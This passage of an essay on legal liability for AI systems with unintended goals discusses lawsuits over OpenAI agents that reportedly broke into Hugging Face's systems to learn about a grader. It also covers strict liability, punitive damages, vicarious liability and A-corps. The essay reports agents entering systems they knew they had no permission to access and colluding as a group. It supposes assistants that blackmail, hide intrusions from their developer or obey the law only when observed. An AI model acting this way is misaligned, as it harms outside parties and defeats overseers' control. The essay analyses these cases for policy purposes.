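In reply to Bonta, Pusateri told the Associated Press that the state appears to "single out" OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI has since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals. Pusateri also said that OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, which contradicts Bonta's account of the subpoenas.

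The point about other labs may hurt OpenAI in court more than it helps. A court can find a whole industry careless, as a federal appeals court suggested in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugboats that lacked radios when few tugs carried them. And if every major lab has identified the problem, OpenAI will have difficulty arguing that nobody could have foreseen it. The improvements since July help more, because they let OpenAI argue that the danger has passed and no injunction is needed.

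Pusateri calls the agents' behaviour "misaligned", meaning that OpenAI did not want it. That may well be true, and it could help OpenAI deny that anybody knowingly attacked Hugging Face. It matters much less against the state's claims, because Bonta does not accuse OpenAI of wanting the attack.

Neither case had a reported ruling by early December 2026. OpenAI would normally respond first with a demurrer, a request to dismiss claims that would fail even if every allegation were true. Defendants in California have 30 days after service to respond, so OpenAI's response to Bonta may not be due until the second half of December.

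### Which rulings would matter?

Several likely rulings would reveal little about how the law treats unspecified objectives.

| Question for the court | Case | Would the answer bear on unspecified objectives? |
|---|---|---|
| Did LASST lose money or property? | LASST | No |
| Does section 1714.46 restrict how OpenAI can deny knowledge? | LASST | Yes, directly |
| Can a company know something through its agents' reasoning? | LASST | Yes, directly |
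| How generally must OpenAI have foreseen the danger? | State | Yes, if the court reaches it |
| Did OpenAI mislead the public about its testing? | State | Hardly |
| Can AI testing be a public nuisance? | State | Only partly, through what OpenAI knew |
| How many violations were there? | State | No |

LASST's case raises the more interesting questions, but a judge could dismiss it for lack of standing before reaching them. The state doesn't have that problem, but it could win on OpenAI's public statements alone, in which case the court would not need to decide what a developer should foresee about its agents' goals.

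A third lawsuit addresses the subject more directly, because its accusation is that AI systems pursue goals nobody specified. On 12 November 2026 four non-profits, with LASST among their lawyers, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They allege in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) that the companies know their systems "do not consistently act in accordance with their intentions" and have no reliable way to control them. If a court accepted that releasing such a system is unfair in itself, a developer could not escape liability by showing that it had tested carefully or had not foreseen the particular harm. The claim would also reach almost every company that trains a large model, which is a reason to expect the court to look for a narrower ground.

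## Should anyone be liable without fault?

The four non-profits want a court to rule it unfair to release systems that nobody can reliably control. Strict liability would be milder, because a company could still release such a system but would have to pay for any harm the system caused, however careful the company had been.

The main argument for strict liability is that negligence can be hard to prove. The injured warehouse worker can point to a missing test, but a person harmed by a large model may be unable to name any precaution that would have corrected its goals. Many such negligence claims would probably fail, even though the developer knowingly took the risk and stood to profit from it.

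Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, rejects the view of van der Merwe and colleagues that tort law should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil, who works mainly on climate change law (Filan 2024, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*), treats AI risk much like pollution. He argues that a developer that does not pay for the risks it creates will take too many, just as a factory that does not pay for the damage from its smoke will produce too much of it.

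### Treating advanced AI like dynamite

A builder who blasts rock must pay a passer-by hit by the rubble, and the owner of a pet tiger must pay a neighbour it bites, even if the builder and the owner took reasonable precautions. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares developing frontier AI to these activities. American courts call an activity abnormally dangerous if it is uncommon and poses a serious and foreseeable danger of physical harm however careful everyone involved is.

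This rule suits learned objectives because the victim need not identify the system's goal or explain how training produced it. The risk must still be foreseeable, but only in general terms. The warehouse robot probably falls outside the rule, since a scanner and a second test building would have removed most of the danger. A frontier model is more likely to qualify because no known precaution makes its goals reliably safe.

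A developer would object that AI is now common. Weil's side could answer that the relevant activity is training and releasing frontier models, which few companies do, just as blasting remains uncommon although many people live in buildings that needed it. That answer is reasonable, but no judge has accepted it yet. The rule also covers only physical harm to people or property, so Hugging Face could not have used it to recover the cost of a break-in that damaged only its data and security. A legislature could write a broader rule.

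### Charging in advance for disasters

Strict liability alone has little effect on the worst risks. A developer that caused a trillion-dollar disaster would go bankrupt long before it had paid, and nobody could sue after human extinction. Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, therefore proposes adding punitive damages to smaller cases, so that a developer pays for the risk of a disaster before one happens. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula:

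S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA).

S is the punitive award. N is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate, and CT is the expected harm that courts could compensate. CP is the plaintiff's loss. EP is how much the risk of disaster would fall if the developer acted to prevent injuries like the plaintiff's, and EA is the average of that figure across all compensable injuries.

Suppose that a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, so N is $100 million. Its developer can also expect it to cause $50 million of smaller harms. One of these costs a company $2 million. If that injury is typical, the punitive award is

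$100 million × (2 / 50) × 1 = $4 million.

| How the model caused the $2 million loss | EP / EA | Punitive award |
|---|---|---|
| It miscalculated a series of invoices | 0.1 | $400,000 |
| A typical injury | 1 | $4 million |
| It broke into the company's systems and hid this from its developer | 3 | $12 million |

These figures are invented, but they illustrate why the formula suits unintended goals. Under it, a developer pays much more for an injury that reveals a dangerous goal than for a mistake that causes the same financial loss.

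The formula also discourages superficial repairs. Suppose the developer filters the model's outputs, which halves the smaller harms, but doesn't change the model's goals. CT falls to $25 million, and a typical $2 million injury now brings a punitive award of $8 million. There are half as many injuries, so the developer can still expect to pay a total of $100 million in punitive damages. It can reduce that total only by making a disaster less likely, or by preventing every smaller injury, in which case nobody could sue. The proposal therefore works poorly if a disaster might happen without smaller accidents first.

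N is the weakest part of the calculation. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI concedes that estimating the size of a disaster that has not happened is a "formidable epistemic challenge", but adds that the difficulty is not unique to liability. A regulator deciding whether to allow a model does face it too, but can act on a rough judgement that the risk is too high, while a jury using this formula needs a number. If one expert put the chance of disaster at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in a million, the typical award would be $4 million under the first estimate and $40,000 under the second.

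Existing law also generally reserves punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. The same commentary argues that state courts could drop this requirement themselves. The US Constitution would still limit the size of awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful. The awards in the table stay below that limit, but if N were $10 billion, the typical award would be 200 times the company's loss.

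### Is the agent on a frolic?

Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for an employee's wrongs even when the employer is not at fault. In *Joel v. Morison* (1834), an English judge said that a master is not liable for a servant who goes "on a frolic of his own". A driver who takes a slightly longer route to a customer is still at work, but one who drives off to visit a friend may not be. Under the modern American version in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites, an employee acts outside the scope of employment during an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer.

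If courts treated AI agents like employees, this exception could release the employer in exactly the cases at issue here:

| What the system did | Is it a frolic? |
|---|---|
| The robot carried a parcel to the loading door | Probably not, since it was making a delivery badly |
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to learn about a grader | Arguable, since they were working on an assigned test but served no purpose of OpenAI's |
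| An office assistant used its employer's servers to earn money for itself | Probably |

The employer's defence gets stronger the further a system's learned objective is from its assigned task. The rule also depends on what the employee intended, which would reopen the dispute over whether an AI system can intend anything.

Some courts use a broader test. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunken sailor returning to his ship opened the valves of a drydock and damaged it. The court held the government liable even though he was not serving the Coast Guard, because such conduct was a characteristic risk of running ships with crews. Unintended goals are similarly a characteristic risk of using trained systems. This is the better test for AI, since an employer does not escape liability just because its agent strayed further. Not every court would apply it so broadly. In *Lisa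 M. v. Henry Mayo Newhall Memorial Hospital* (1995), the California Supreme Court refused to hold a hospital vicariously liable for a technician's sexual assault on a patient.

A more basic obstacle is that an AI system is not an employee. Mukherjee and Chang point out in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) that agency law describes a relationship between two persons. They call the result an "enterprise responsibility gap", in which an organisation profits from what its AI system does but may escape liability for the harm. Courts would have to extend the doctrine by analogy and decide what counts as a wrong by a machine.

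Even then, the doctrine might make the wrong company pay, because the robot works for the warehouse, which had no part in training it. *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (Boeglin, 2026) suggests deciding who pays by looking at how the developer shaped the system. If the system is fully under control and serves only its user, the user should perhaps pay for the harm. If the developer has not brought it fully under control, or has left it serving the developer's own interests, the developer should pay. On this view the robot's developer would pay, because the robot did not do what its user told it.

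### Dogs and tigers

Animals act for themselves, and nobody can sue them. As Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) explain in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, modern law attributes harm done by an owned animal to a person. The owner of a wild animal such as a tiger is strictly liable. For a domestic animal, the traditional rule imposes strict liability only if the owner knows or has reason to know that the animal has abnormally dangerous tendencies. Lawyers sometimes call this the "one free bite" rule when it applies to dogs, and many American states have abolished it for them by statute.

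The known-propensity rule suits learned objectives because a court considers what the animal tends to do, not what it wants. Under this rule, the developer would not be strictly liable for the robot's first accident if it had no reason to suspect the tendency. Once the developer knew that the robot headed for doors, it would be strictly liable for every later injury of that sort. The rule would be stricter for software in one respect. Robots with identical parameters share the same tendency, so an accident in one warehouse would put the developer on notice about all of them, whereas a bite by one dog reveals little about other dogs.

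The main objection to the free bite is that it rewards ignorance. A developer that never tests its robot may never gain the knowledge that would make it liable. The words "reason to know" address this problem only if earlier signs should have made the developer suspicious.

Weil's tiger analogy avoids this problem because a tiger's owner is liable from the first bite. The law treats dogs as less dangerous than tigers because people have lived with dogs for thousands of years and know that most are harmless. Nobody has comparable experience of a newly trained model, which is a good reason to treat powerful new models as tigers at first. This reasoning is less convincing for a robot that a scanner can stop.

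### Funds and insurance

A compensation fund pays victims without deciding who was at fault. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2019) proposes guarantee schemes modelled on those in finance, such as the schemes that repay depositors when a bank fails. The AI industry would at least partly fund them. They would pay when a lawsuit was unlikely to succeed because the system's conduct or the type of harm was unforeseeable, or when suing would cost too much.

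Erdélyi and Erdélyi would rather have a fund pay for unforeseeable harm than impose strict liability, which they think would punish innovation and merely avoid the problems of foreseeability and fault. Supporters of strict liability want to avoid those problems, so the second criticism is not very damaging. With a fund, somebody would still have to decide whether the harm was foreseeable. A developer might also welcome a finding that it was not, since the fund would then pay instead of the developer.

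Mukherjee and Chang suggest no-fault funds for widespread, less serious harms, citing the US programme for vaccine injuries. An excise tax pays for that programme, at 75 cents for each disease that a dose prevents. A similar flat levy on AI systems would fund quick compensation, but a developer would pay the same whether or not it had looked for unintended goals.

Compulsory insurance can preserve the incentive if insurers charge riskier developers more. Harvard College (2026) announced a February talk in which Weil would argue for insurance requirements that grow with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. An insurer that refused cover, or charged a very high price, could then delay a release. Capabilities are a practical basis for the amount of cover because they are easier to measure than goals. But two equally capable models would need the same cover even if only one had a dangerous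 aim, so the insurer would have to check for dangerous aims when setting the price.

Learned goals are also hard to insure because they can make every copy fail in the same circumstances. Suppose an insurer covers 100 robots for a year. If each has an independent 1% chance of an accident, the insurer expects one claim and would very rarely face more than five. If the robots instead have a 1% chance of all having accidents that year because of a shared goal, the average is still one claim, but the insurer would probably see no claims for decades and then 100 at once. Private insurers may refuse such risks or demand very high premiums. A government could cover the largest losses, charge each developer according to its risk, and spend the proceeds on research that would make those risks easier to insure.

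### Could the AI system owe the duty itself?

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that would pay for the damage they caused. Alexander and colleagues distinguish two kinds of legal personhood. The law creates one kind for practical purposes, as it does for companies. It recognises the other kind in human beings, which international bodies call legal identity and which brings basic rights such as freedom from slavery. Alexander and colleagues expect growing strain if the law treats every future AI system as an object, for instance when people want to marry companion robots or leave them money. But compensating an injured worker would require only the kind of personhood companies have, with assets that a court can take.

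Arbel and colleagues develop this into a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which people would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Agents would act for it through digital keys, which would let a victim trace an action to the A-corp and its human owner. The A-corp would have no frolic defence, because anything an agent did with its key would count as the A-corp's own act.

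Arbel and colleagues want to influence AI agents directly because people cannot monitor everything an agent does or know precisely what it is pursuing. Almost any goal requires money and computing power. So if a court can take an A-corp's assets after it causes harm, an agent that plans ahead has a reason to avoid causing harm whatever its goal, even if nobody knows what that goal is.

This ingenious answer to unspecified objectives works only on systems that take penalties into account. A court could bankrupt the warehouse robot's A-corp and the robot would still drive to the door, because it never learned anything about damages. Language-model agents can read about a penalty and change their plans, but it may be unclear whose assets matter to them. During the attack on Hugging Face, some agents ruined their own chance of passing to help the group. Arbel and colleagues expect agents to share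 keys only with other agents whose goals they trust, and A-corps that choose badly to lose their assets and disappear. That could take years, and outsiders would suffer many of the losses in the meantime.

### Would this shield developers?

A-corps would have limited liability by default, so their owners could normally lose only what they had invested. A developer might put a risky agent into an A-corp with $100,000 in assets. If the agent caused $2 million of harm, the victim might recover only 5% of it.

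Arbel and colleagues reply that courts can already make owners pay when they leave a company with too little capital, and that a developer would remain liable for negligently creating a harmful system. But a victim suing the developer would have to prove negligence, which strict liability is meant to make unnecessary. Arbel and colleagues would accept unlimited liability if experience showed a need for it. A simpler protection would be to require every A-corp to hold enough capital or insurance before its agents could act.

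Personhood could also weaken California's rule against defendants blaming an AI system's autonomy. Defendants can still blame another person or entity, and an A-corp would be an entity, so a developer could ask the jury to assign most of the blame to the A-corp. Any law creating A-corps should state that their liability adds to the developer's rather than replacing it.

Boeglin is sceptical of legal personhood for AI, and Mukherjee and Chang would also keep the duties on people. They use "fluid agency" to describe behaviour that is partly random, changes through interaction with users and adapts to new settings. They argue that such behaviour can make it impossible to separate the person's contribution to a result from the machine's. In those cases, they want courts to treat the two contributions as equivalent and hold whoever controlled the design and deployment responsible. This could mean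 strict liability for developers and deployers in dangerous fields, with reduced liability for those that followed good practice in testing and monitoring.

The premise does not always hold. The robot's learned goal, for example, can be traced to its training in one building. Mukherjee and Chang's rule would be more useful for an assistant that had worked with the same user for months. But the reduction for good practice could weaken the rule, because a developer that had completed every test on an approved list would gain less from looking for a goal those tests could not detect.

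### Building systems that follow the law

Another approach is to train AI systems to follow the law whatever else they pursue. Kolt and colleagues describe systems that would obey any legal rule that a person in their position must obey, even if the rule does not yet bind machines. For example, such a system would not commit fraud to make a sale. A developer would have to decide which country's laws apply, how the system should interpret them, and how much assurance of compliance is enough.

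Boeglin describes law as a way to teach AI systems how to behave, as well as a way to judge what they do. The law already has detailed rules on whom an agent serves, how to interpret an unclear instruction, and what an agent must not do even for its principal. An assistant that had learned these rules would not blackmail a hotel owner to get its user a cheaper room.

This approach limits the damage from an unintended goal without requiring anyone to find the goal. But developers would have to train systems to follow the law, and that training could also go wrong. A system rewarded for obeying the law in tests might learn to obey it only when it seemed to be under observation. Knowing a rule is not enough either, since many of OpenAI's agents recognised that they had no permission to enter Hugging Face's systems and went in anyway. The approach would also be of little use for the robot, which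 needs to stop when someone is in its way, because knowing tort law would not help it do that.

Kolt and colleagues present the approach as a minimum, not a substitute for regulating developers. It could also strengthen liability, because once reliable methods exist for training systems to follow the law, a developer that did not use them would struggle to show that it had taken reasonable care.

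### What would each rule lead a developer to spend?

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $50 million of harm through an unintended goal. A new method of searching for such goals costs $100,000 and, with the resulting repairs, would reduce that chance to 0.2%. The search is worthwhile because it cuts the expected harm from $500,000 to $100,000. But the method is so new that a victim would have only a 10% chance of proving that skipping it was careless.

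| Rule | Expected payments without the search | With the search | Does the search save the developer money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $50,000 | $0 | No |
| Strict liability | $500,000 | $100,000 | Yes |
| Vicarious liability, if courts call half of such cases frolics | $250,000 | $50,000 | Yes |
| Known propensity, if the developer has no warning signs | $0 | $0 | No |
| Strict liability for an A-corp with $5 million in assets | $50,000 | $10,000 | No |
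| Compensation fund with a flat levy | The levy | The same levy | No |
| Compulsory insurance, if the price reflects the search | $500,000 plus costs | $100,000 plus costs | Yes |

Strict liability works well here because it lets the developer, rather than a court, decide whether the search is worthwhile. For an obvious precaution, such as testing the warehouse robot in a second building, negligence should work almost as well, since the worker could easily prove that skipping the test was careless. Strict liability therefore has the greatest advantage when the precaution is a new method, and finding a large model's unintended goals will probably require new methods.

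Strict liability also gives a developer less reason to avoid learning about problems with its model. Under negligence, a worrying test result can become the evidence that proves the developer was at fault. A developer that has to pay regardless of fault gains much less by not knowing, though it could still face punitive damages if it released the model without acting on a bad result.

The A-corp row applies to any company with few assets, including a small start-up. Such a company saves only $40,000 by spending $100,000, because it could never pay more than $5 million. Strict liability therefore requires compulsory insurance, at least for companies that could cause more harm than they could pay for.

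The strongest argument against strict liability is that it could discourage developers from releasing useful models. If a model's users receive most of its benefits and its developer pays for all of its harm, the developer may withhold a model that does much more good than harm. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* observes that innovative technologies, such as Covid vaccines, SpaceX launches and mobile phone towers, have often had limited exposure to lawsuits. This history does not show that protection from lawsuits caused the innovation. The launches are also a mixed example, because US law requires launch companies to insure against claims from outsiders up to a set amount, and the government may pay for losses above it. A similar arrangement could keep AI developers in business after a serious accident, but they would have little reason to search for unintended goals unless doing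 so lowered their premiums.
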